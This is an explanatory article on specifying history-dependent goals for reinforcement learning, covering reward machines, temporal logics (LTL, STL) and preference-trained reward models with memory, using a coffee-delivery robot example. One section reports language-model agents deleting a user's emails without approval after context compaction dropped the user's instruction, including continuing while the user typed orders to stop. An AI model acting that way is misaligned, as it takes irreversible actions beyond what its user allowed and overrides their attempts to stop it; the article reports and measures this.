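# Learned preference models and formal temporal specifications for goals that depend on history

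## Goals that depend on what happened before

Whether a history-dependent goal is met depends on earlier events, or their order, as well as on the current situation. If the goal is "Fetch the coffee, then deliver it", a robot standing in the right office has succeeded only if it picked up coffee on the way. Engineers mainly specify such goals either by writing them in a formal language for sequences of events or by training a model on people's judgements of whole stretches of behaviour. Both methods are usually used for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

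### The decision process and its reward

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s, a, s')$, the number the agent receives for that step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions in one run. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

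Dynamics are Markov if the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that it is usually much easier to make the dynamics Markov than the reward. It is usually easy to describe a robot's surroundings so that its movements are Markov, but people often want to reward behaviour that stretches over time, such as answering a request, and then no single state is enough to determine the reward.

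This is a practical problem because the usual algorithms compute a value for each state from the reward available there and the values of the states that can follow. If a state should be rewarded after one history but not after another, it has no single value.

### The coffee robot

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains its method with the example of a robot that moves around an office floor laid out as a grid. One square has a coffee machine, another is the office where the coffee is wanted, and several have decorations, here plants, that break when the robot steps on them. The robot must get coffee (c), then reach the office (o), and never step on a plant (d). It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee and 0 for everything else. The run ends at the delivery or at the first broken plant, so "never" means "not before the coffee arrives".

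Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a route through the same floor, which is 12 squares wide and 9 high. The robot starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and then moves down through (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). That run earns 1. A second robot that starts at (4, 6) and goes straight down twice should earn nothing, because it arrives without coffee. But its last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), is the same as the first robot's. If the state is the robot's position, no function $r(s, a, s')$ can give 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

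The policy has the same problem. The first robot visits (4, 6) twice, and the correct move is left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy whose only input is the position must use the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, both times. *Reward Machines* and its successors are partly a response to this problem, which also occurs in simpler settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes an agent that earns a reward for coffee only if someone ordered it earlier and has not yet received it. If the agent's state omits earlier orders, the agent may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all the time whether or not anyone wants it, depending on how often people order and how much effort a cup takes.

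### Memory as added state

Adding information to the state solves the problem in both cases. The coffee robot's state can include an extra yes-or-no entry, "has coffee", which starts at "no" and switches to "yes" at the coffee machine. The two robots that step from (4, 5) into the office are then in different states, one with coffee and one without, so a reward that depends only on the current step can differ between them. This makes the problem larger, because 108 squares with two possible memory values make 216 combinations to learn about. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the general point that a reward can be history-dependent relative to the states of the environment and still be Markov relative to pairs of an environment state and a memory state.

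A goal is therefore history-dependent only relative to a choice of state. A robot with a weight sensor in its tray would have had "has coffee" in its state from the start, so its task would not have been history-dependent.

Treating the whole history as the state would make every reward that depends on the past Markov, but the agent would never be in the same state twice within a run, and what it learned after one history would not carry over to another. Bacchus and colleagues also note that the number of possible histories is infinite, so nobody can specify a reward for each one separately, and that searching directly over policies that map histories to actions takes a great deal of computation. A useful memory keeps only the few facts about the past that matter to the reward.

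Deciding which facts to remember is harder than the coffee robot suggests, because slightly different goals require remembering different facts. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) takes a reward for having coffee after a "bring-coffee" command and makes it Markov by adding an entry to the state for whether the command has ever been given. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* instead adds an entry for whether an order is still open. With the first entry, one command in the morning is enough for every later cup that day to earn reward, while with the second, each order earns reward only once.

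Bacchus and colleagues describe several such variants: reward for every state in which the goal holds after the command, for only the first such state, or only if the goal is achieved within $k$ steps. The last variant requires a count of steps since the command, whereas a single yes-or-no entry was enough before. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a care robot that must ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The robot has to track both the time and the dose, since a second pill within the eight hours should bring a penalty. Whoever designs the memory therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, what counts as doing the task.

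An engineer can design this memory by hand, as with "has coffee", but Bacchus and colleagues warned that extending the state well generally takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the extended problem must stay small. They proposed letting the engineer state the goal in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences, and having an algorithm build the extra state from the formula.

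### Propositions and the labelling function

A memory like "has coffee" does not need to follow every detail of the robot's movements. It needs to register a few events. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the current moment, such as "at the coffee machine", and the coffee task uses three of them: c, o and d. A labelling function is the detector that connects these facts to the environment. For each step it returns the set of propositions that are true, so the step from (4, 6) to (3, 6) gets the label {c}, and a step onto an ordinary square gets the empty label. With labels in place, the successful run looks like this:

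| Step | Square | Label | Has coffee? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | none | no | – |
| 1 | (3, 6) | c | yes | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | none | yes | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | none | yes | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | o | yes | 1 |

The "has coffee" column depends only on the label column, so an engineer could reuse the memory on a floor with a different layout by replacing only the labelling function. Once the labels are known, the memory also changes deterministically, even where the robot's movements are random.

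This works only if the labels carry enough information to determine the reward, which Parac and colleagues require in their definition. On the grid, "at the coffee machine" can be used to mean "has coffee" because every visit to the machine yields a cup. In a real building the machine may be empty. Then c is still true, the memory switches to "yes", and the robot gets its reward for reaching the office without coffee. Detectors also make mistakes. Most methods that learn a memory from experience assume a perfect labelling function, and Parac and colleagues object that real-world sensors and AI models are rarely perfect.

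### Two sources for the memory

In the first approach, a person supplies the rule for updating the memory by writing the goal as a temporal logic formula or as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one at a time. The automaton's current state serves as the memory. Two working states are enough for the coffee robot, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", plus a way for the run to end.

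On the second route nobody writes the rule down. People look at pairs of trajectories and choose the better one, and a model learns to predict their choices. If their choices depend on what happened earlier in a run, the model has to find out for itself what to carry forward. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, set this up with a hidden state $h$. At each step the model updates it by a learned rule, $h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$, and the reward $R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$ may depend on it. Their reason for learning the rule is that the information which would make the reward Markov is typically not known beforehand. One of their test tasks is close to the coffee robot: a treasure pays out only if the agent has already collected a key, and the state contains only the agent's position. (Their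 models learned from total scores that a program assigned to each trajectory, which is a richer signal than a person's choice between two.)

A state such as "has coffee" is easier to interpret than a learned hidden state because its author chose what it means. A learned hidden state is a list of numbers, and somebody has to work out afterwards what it represents. It may not represent anything in the office. Early and colleagues point out that it can equally be psychological, a record of how earlier moments influenced the evaluator's view of later ones.

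### Order in language-model agents

The same structure appears in agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools such as "read email" or "delete email". Under the rule "ask for confirmation before deleting", a deletion is acceptable only if the user approved it first, but the mailbox looks the same afterwards either way. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a customer-service agent that opened an order and disclosed its details before confirming who was asking. Looking up an order is an ordinary part of that job, and it was a leak here only because it came before the identity check.

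Tests of the final state miss such violations. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents, the score depends on whether the database ends in the correct state and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) concede in *τ-bench* that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

A language-model agent also has its own memory, called its context, which is the text of the session so far and holds both the rule and the record of any approval. When the text grows too long, many systems replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Willison (2026) reproduced a post by Summer Yue, who had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction,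 and the agent began deleting emails while Yue typed orders to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment with an inbox of 460 emails, where the user's instruction was the only safeguard on the delete tool. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 afterwards. The summary had lost the user's rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the rule survived. The 100 sessions branch off from only 20 summaries, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) similarly reports that of three rules that existed only in the context, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth,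 while the goal and the agent's progress survived because the agent could read its files again.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the rule to the agent right after compaction, and violations fell to 13 sessions in 100. In one of those 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails. A checklist would have found the question that the rule requires, but the agent deleted the emails without first getting an answer.

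## From a written formula to a reward an agent can learn from

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the rule the email agent broke (no deletion before approval) in one short formula. A program can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, which supplies both the agent's memory and its reward.

### Writing the goal as a formula

An LTL formula joins propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds operators that refer to later steps. LTL itself describes sequences that never end. The coffee robot's runs do end, so its goal belongs in LTLf, which has the same symbols but applies them to a finite sequence of labels:

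| Formula | Read as | Holds at step $t$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | there is a step $t+1$, and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds at $t$ or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds at $t$ and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds at $t$ or some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $t$ until just before it |

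X and U are enough to define F and G, and *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) includes no other temporal operators in its grammar. $F\varphi$ is short for "true $U\,\varphi$", and $G\varphi$ is short for $\neg F \neg\varphi$.

The email rule becomes $\neg\text{delete}\ U\ \text{approve}$. $U$ also requires the approval to arrive at some point, so an agent that never gets an answer and never deletes anything violates the formula. Adding "$\vee\ G\,\neg\text{delete}$" lets that agent satisfy it.

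With c for the coffee machine, o for the office and d for a broken plant, the coffee goal is

$$F(c \wedge F\,o)\ \wedge\ G\,\neg d.$$

The robot must be at the coffee machine at some step, be in the office at that step or a later one, and never break a plant. The nesting enforces the order, since $F\,c \wedge F\,o$ would also accept a robot that visits the office before the coffee machine. The engineer can leave out the order where it does not matter. For example, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, write "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" as $F(\text{wood} \wedge F\,\text{factory}) \wedge F(\text{iron} \wedge F\,\text{factory})$.

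### From the formula to an automaton

A formula judges a whole run, but the agent needs a memory that it can update at every step. One way to build it is to work out, after each label, what the rest of the run still has to achieve. At the start that is the full formula. Once the robot has coffee, only $F\,o \wedge G\,\neg d$ remains, and after the delivery only $G\,\neg d$. A broken plant leaves a requirement that nothing can fulfil. No sequence of labels produces a fifth remainder, so the automaton has four states:

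| Current state | d | c, no d | o, no d | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | plant broken | has coffee | no coffee | no coffee |
| has coffee | plant broken | has coffee | delivered | has coffee |
| delivered | plant broken | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| plant broken | plant broken | plant broken | plant broken | plant broken |

The automaton starts in "no coffee" and accepts a run that ends in "delivered". (A square with both the coffee machine and the office would lead straight from "no coffee" to "delivered", because F counts the current step. The office floor has no such square.)

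The successful run from the office floor has the labels {c}, none, none, {o}. The automaton moves to "has coffee", stays there for two steps and ends in "delivered", so it accepts. Another robot's run has the labels {o}, {c}, {d}, {o}. The first visit to the office leaves the automaton's state unchanged, the coffee machine moves the automaton to "has coffee", and the plant moves it to "plant broken". The robot then reaches the office with coffee, but no transition leads out of "plant broken", so the automaton rejects.

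Software can do this translation for any LTLf formula. Camacho and colleagues say the worst case is double-exponential, so a formula of length $n$ may need on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states, but they add that some tools work well in practice. Rewarding several goals at once also multiplies the states, so two goals with four states each can need sixteen.

### The product with the environment

To use the automaton as a memory, the agent tracks a pair $\langle s, q\rangle$ of an environment state and an automaton state. The decision problem over these pairs is the product. Its transition probabilities are

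$$p'(\langle s',q'\rangle \mid \langle s,q\rangle, a)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\delta(q, L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the transition table. The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows the label. A step earns 1 if it takes the automaton into "delivered" from another state, and 0 otherwise.

This reward is Markov because it depends only on the current pair and the next pair. Any reward based only on position would be the same for both robots' moves from (4, 5) into the office, but those moves are now different steps. One goes from ⟨(4, 5), has coffee⟩ to ⟨(4, 4), delivered⟩, and the other goes from ⟨(4, 5), no coffee⟩ to ⟨(4, 4), no coffee⟩.

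The robot's starting square, (4, 6), now has one value for each memory state. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. With coffee, the robot is two steps from delivery, so its best return is 0.9. Without coffee, it is four steps away, so its best return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The best action also differs, down in one case and left in the other, and a policy can include both because it chooses an action for each pair of square and memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so ordinary learning algorithms can work on the product directly.

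### Reward machines

An automaton accepts or rejects a run, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward at each step. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs these rewards as it changes state. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it by a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a set of terminal states that end the run, a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ that maps the current state and label to the next state, and a reward function $\delta_r$. In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ is a number. In the general version, $\delta_r(u)$ is itself a reward function over $(s,a,s')$, so a designer could, for example, penalise fast movement only while the robot carries a cup. An ordinary Markov reward function is a reward machine with one state.

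Turning an automaton into a reward machine requires a decision about when to pay. Camacho and colleagues pay at every step at which the run so far satisfies the formula. With the coffee formula as written, a robot that had delivered its coffee could stand still and earn 1 per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this because their runs end at the delivery or at a broken plant, which leaves only "no coffee" and "has coffee" as working states. Camacho and colleagues instead add a clause to the formula:

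$$G(c \rightarrow G(o \leftrightarrow \text{final})).$$

Here "final" is true only at the last step, which LTLf can express as $\neg X\,\text{true}$. After the robot gets the coffee, the formula allows it to be in the office only at the last step. One step after the delivery, the run no longer satisfies the formula, and the rewards stop.

### Learning from steps that did not happen

A reward machine is also useful because the agent can read it. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards

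$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example above.

Suppose a robot without coffee steps from (4, 5) into the office and earns 0. The agent has the machine's tables, so it can compute that the same step with coffee would have earned 1 and ended the run, and it can update the estimate for "has coffee" as well. The robot thus learns the last step of a delivery before it has ever delivered coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these computed steps counterfactual experiences, and each real step yields one for every machine state. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this is valid because the machine does not alter the environment's dynamics, so the robot would have landed on the same square whatever the machine's state.

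Camacho and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on the office floor, on a crafting game modelled on Minecraft and on a task of touching moving balls in order, with 30 runs in each. The method learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning in all three. Ordinary Q-learning also had the machine state as an input, so memory alone does not explain the difference. Some of the gain came from sharing between tasks, because the agent practised several tasks in turn and the method updated its estimates for all of them at every step.

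They also added reward shaping, which gives extra reward along the way without changing which policies are best. Each machine state gets a potential $\Phi$, and a step from state $u$ to state $u'$ earns an additional $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$. Their potentials for the coffee task are −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the end of a run. Shaping raises the total discounted reward of every run by the same 0.9, so the ranking of the runs is unchanged. A robot without coffee now earns 0.9 for breaking a plant, but one that wanders forever without coffee earns 0.09 per step, which also comes to 0.9 after discounting. The successful four-step run earns 1.629. Shaping sped up learning in the two grid worlds and made no difference in the ball task, the only one that used a neural network.

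### Goals without an end

Some goals have no last step at which to check them. A patrol robot that must keep returning to rooms a and b has the goal $G\,F\,a \wedge G\,F\,b$, which means that at every moment, the robot will visit each room again. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the example of swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there, $F\,G\,\text{up}$.

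These goals require LTL's original semantics, defined on infinite sequences, and a different acceptance rule for the automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For $F\,G\,\text{up}$, the automaton also has to guess the moment from which the pendulum will stay up. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) have the agent make guesses of this type through extra actions.

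The objective changes as well. A run either satisfies the formula or does not, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfaction,

$$\max_\pi\ \Pr_\pi(\text{the labels of the run satisfy } \varphi).$$

Reinforcement learning still needs a reward at each step. Bozkurt and colleagues give a small reward $r$ in each accepting state and multiply all later rewards by $1-r$. In other states they give no reward and multiply later rewards by $1-r^2$, which is closer to 1, so steps spent outside accepting states reduce the return only slightly. A run that is always in an accepting state has a return of exactly 1.

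For other runs the match is approximate. An agent that passes through an accepting state on every tenth step forever satisfies the condition with certainty, but its return, counted from one of those states, is about 0.56 for $r = 0.1$, 0.92 for $r = 0.01$ and 0.99 for $r = 0.001$. Yang and colleagues therefore classify earlier schemes of this type as objectives that equal the LTL objective only in an unreachable limit. They also prove that, for goals that can't be decided within any fixed number of steps, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many steps in an unknown environment.

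### Scoring how strongly a formula holds

A robot arm or a car produces measurements rather than yes-or-no events. Signal temporal logic (STL) therefore replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities and puts time bounds on the operators, so $F_{[0,4]}$ means "at some point within the next 4 seconds". It assigns each formula a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the scoring rules: an inequality $y > b$ scores $y - b$, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. $F$ therefore takes the largest score in its time window, and $G$ takes the smallest.

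Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of the office door in 4 seconds and stay more than 0.5 metres from the nearest plant throughout:

$$F_{[0,4]}(\text{door} < 1)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,4]}(\text{plant} > 0.5).$$

One run, measured once a second, gives these distances and margins in metres:

| Second | Door | 1 − door | Plant | Plant − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
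| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The door part scores 0.4, the value at its best moment, and the plant part scores 0.3, the value at its worst. The whole formula scores 0.3, the lower of the two, so measurement errors below 0.3 metres could not change whether it is satisfied. With a deadline of 3 seconds instead of 4, the door part would score −0.2, and so would the whole formula.

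A graded score is attractive as a reward because it measures how close a failed attempt came to satisfying the formula. But maximising the average score can lead the agent to the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1, while another satisfies it nine times in ten with a margin of 0.5 and otherwise fails by 0.05. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.445 against 0.1, even though it violates the formula in a tenth of its runs. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) acknowledge in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* that their own reward has this problem whenever the environment is random, and Bozkurt and colleagues choose not to optimise expected robustness for the same reason.

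Krsmanović and Finkbeiner reward the agent at each step for the change in the score of the run so far. Their specifications are trees with STL formulas at the leaves and inner nodes such as "in sequence" or "at least three of these five". This reward causes a problem with safety rules, because once the robot has come too close to a plant, the minimum over the run cannot recover and the robot's later actions no longer change the score. They therefore add a penalty for each further step that violates the rule.

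### Reward machines over measured signals

Robustness is a maximum or minimum over a run's past, so a reward based on it depends on history. In 2026, two groups combined STL with reward machines in different ways.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues keep a small hand-written machine and let STL formulas trigger its transitions. In one test an agent balances a pole on a cart and must drive first to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. It earns 1 per step at the start, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents settled on the left, where 2 per step was safe income. The designers then wrote a formula for being stuck,

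$$F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}(x<0),$$

which holds if the cart stays left of the centre for 300 steps, beginning somewhere between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ends the run when the formula becomes true. Without it, some of the ten training runs ended with a total reward of around 800; with it, all ten reached about 3,000.

Their other main result is harder to attribute to STL. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, their method averaged a reward of 0.98 on the largest grid, compared with 0.20 for a standard algorithm. But the formulas in that test use only the yes-or-no facts "has key" and "door open", so an ordinary reward machine might have done as well.

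Bozkurt and colleagues compile the whole STL formula into an automaton with timers. If a rule requires the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of an event, the automaton adds an entry for that event to its memory and starts a timer. They limit the memory to 50 entries and treat overflow as a failure. Their main task has the structure of the coffee goal plus a deadline. The agent must reach a region on the right, then one on the left, never leave the safe interval, and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit.

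They compared the method with agents that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements and with a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. Without the deadline, agents using the compiled machine soon satisfied the formula in every run in all five simulated environments, and the alternatives matched them in only one. With the deadline, the alternatives did much worse, while agents using the compiled machine still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. The alternatives also trained on a different reward, the robustness score, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the memory from that of the reward.

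### Who writes the machine

These methods all need a formula or machine and a labelling function, and engineers have usually written both by hand. Olivieri and colleagues reduce the work on labels by letting the formula contain conditions such as "within distance $r$ of the object, with ID H123 and a weight below 10", which a general-purpose solver evaluates. Because the condition explicitly includes the target's coordinates, the agent can also learn from failures through hindsight experience replay, which treats the place it reached as if that had been the target. Counterfactual experiences alone cannot do this because they vary the machine state but not the target. If the robot never gets to the office, none of them contains a delivery. On continuous control tasks with complex goals, combining hindsight replay with counterfactual experiences did better than counterfactual experiences alone.

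Language models can now write the reward machine itself. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) starts from task descriptions in plain English, such as an instruction to collect three coloured balls in a fixed order without taking a box. A language model reads all the descriptions for an environment and proposes a shared set of propositions. It then writes a reward machine for each task, splitting the task into independent parts where it can. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, serves as the labelling function by picking out the images in which each proposition is true. One open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, does both jobs.

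Since the labels contain errors, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Suppose the task is "reach a red object" on a grid where every object has both a colour and a shape, and the detector catches 90% of true facts and raises false alarms 5% of the time. If the detector reports "red" but no shape, a machine that took the report as true would mark the task as complete. The agent instead assigns 94% probability to "not there yet", because red without a shape cannot occur. If the detector reports "red" and "circle", the agent assigns 84% to "reached". The reward at each step is the change in the machine's expected total reward so far.

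In 114 of 120 attempts, the generated machine accepted the same event sequences, up to length 15, as one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed. When given the expert's propositions, the model succeeded in all 120 attempts. When the task was not split and the model had to write a single machine for all of it, it failed every time on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which allow several valid orders.

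Agents then learned from stored trajectories. The competing methods imitated the stored behaviour or asked the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task, and where the images did not show which steps the agent had already completed, their policies had a recurrent memory. Success rates for six of the twelve tasks were:

| Task | Best competing method | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
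| Grid: red, then green, then blue triangle | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Grid: all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: cube into the drawer, window open | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Robot arm: close drawer and window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 3D room: red, blue, green ball in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3D room: a ball, then a box, then another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 |

A smaller experiment suggests that memory is the reason. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", Parac and Ardon measured how well the vision-language model's estimates of progress matched the true order of the images, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.54 on its own and 0.88 when the grid marked visited objects in yellow. It scored 0.99 when the labels were used to split the run at the first triangle and the model judged each part separately.

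Parac and Ardon trained their agents with expert-written propositions and machines and tested the generated ones separately, so these success rates do not yet describe a system that goes from an English sentence to a trained agent unaided. They also needed some correctly labeled trajectories to estimate the detector's error rates. Detection was the weaker half of the system, since perfect labels raised success on the task of closing and locking the drawer and window from 0.53 to 0.97.

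## From human comparisons to a reward model with memory

Training a reward model requires only people's choices between pairs of runs, not a formula or a labelling function. Whether the model can learn a goal like "coffee, then office" depends on how it computes a run's score.

### Turning choices into scores

People find it easier to choose between two runs than to rate one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which relative judgements were also less variable, partly because a rater who gives marks has to keep a scale in mind, and that scale drifts.

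The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects choices to scores. If trajectory $A$ has score $G(A)$ and trajectory $B$ has score $G(B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 3 gives 0.953. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger player wins.

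Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$ over all comparisons, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. A prediction of 0.953 for the chosen run gives a loss of 0.049, and a prediction of 0.5 gives $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If the person picks the run that the model scored 3 lower, the loss is 3.049. The gap between two runs' scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose between them. If people prefer $A$ nine times in ten, the average loss is lowest when $A$'s score is higher by $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

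Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While their agent practises, a person compares short clips of its behaviour, the reward model trains on the answers, and the agent learns from the updated rewards. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 0.05 and a single mistaken answer adds at most about 3 to the loss.

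In their model, a clip's score is the sum of the learned rewards for its steps, $G=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this as the standard framework.

### Why a sum over steps cannot learn an order

On the office floor, two robots start at (4, 6), visit the coffee machine and the office, and return to the start. One gets the coffee first and the other goes to the office first:

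| Move | Coffee first | Office first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left to the coffee machine | down to (4, 5) |
| 2 | right to (4, 6) | down to the office |
| 3 | down to (4, 5) | up to (4, 5) |
| 4 | down to the office | up to (4, 6) |
| 5 | up to (4, 5) | left to the coffee machine |
| 6 | up to (4, 6) | right to (4, 6) |

Both robots make the same six moves from the same squares. Whatever reward the model assigns to each move, the two totals are equal, so it predicts 0.5 and its loss on this pair is 0.693. More comparisons like this one do not help, because any change to the network shifts both totals by the same amount, so these pairs have no effect on training. Other comparisons can still teach the model that both places are worth visiting, but an agent trained on it would then visit them in whichever order is quicker.

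A model that tracks whether the robot has coffee can give 3 points for entering the office with coffee and 0 for everything else. The first robot scores 3 and the second scores 0. The prediction is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049.

Discounting does not solve this problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the model gives 10 for reaching the coffee machine and 1 for reaching the office. The coffee-first robot correctly scores higher, with 10.7 against 7.5 for the office-first robot. But the model has learned only that coffee should come early. A robot that waits ten moves and then does everything in the right order scores 3.7, well below the robot that got the order wrong.

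Many tasks don't need a memory, which helps explain why the memoryless form is still used. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted sum, with 350 human-labelled comparisons of paths around obstacles. The raters cared about qualities such as clearance and smoothness, which a model can largely judge one step at a time from suitable measurements. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

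Christiano and colleagues knew about the limitation and suggested in a footnote letting the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations and modelling it with a recurrent network. But their clips lasted only one or two seconds, and raters can express a preference about the order of two events only if both are in the clip. A reward model with memory therefore also needs comparisons of long enough stretches of behaviour.

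### A hidden state that the agent can see

Early and colleagues replace the plain sum with one in which each reward also depends on their hidden state $h$:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}).$$

The network has to learn the starting value of $h$, the rule that updates it at each step and the reward $R$ together, using only a total for each trajectory. The method treats this as multiple instance learning, in which each label belongs to a bag of items and the model has to infer what each item contributed.

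They compared four networks. The baseline scores every step separately and adds up the results, so it has no memory. The other three use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and what it discards:

- One reads the whole trajectory and predicts the total from its final hidden state. To get a reward for a single step, they subtract the total it predicts just before the step from the total just after.
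- Another computes a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds these up, so training adjusts the step rewards directly.
- The last does the same but also feeds the current step's features straight into the reward calculation. The hidden state then only has to hold information about the past.

In four of the five test tasks, an agent moves around a square with a treasure zone. One of these is Key, the key-and-treasure task described earlier. In Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. In Charger, the treasure zone gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the fifth task, a lunar lander has to spend 50 steps on the pad, take off again and hover.

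On the Key task, the mean squared error in predicting the total reward was 7.76 for the memoryless model and 0.39 for the last LSTM design. Since the treasure gives a reward of 1 per step, the typical error fell from about 2.8 steps' worth of treasure to about 0.6. The LSTM that predicted only totals did slightly better, at 0.36, but its error on individual steps was about ten times that of the last design (0.010 against 0.001). The difference on individual steps matters more because the agent learns from the step rewards.

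An agent that sees only its position, like the coffee robot, cannot use such a reward, so Early and colleagues add the learned hidden state to what the agent observes at every step. This serves the same purpose as the product with an automaton, but a list of learned numbers replaces the automaton's state. Agents that received the true reward without any hidden state performed poorly. Agents given the last design's rewards and hidden states came close to those given the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better than them on Timer and the lander. On the lander, agents using the other two LSTMs almost never learned to hover.

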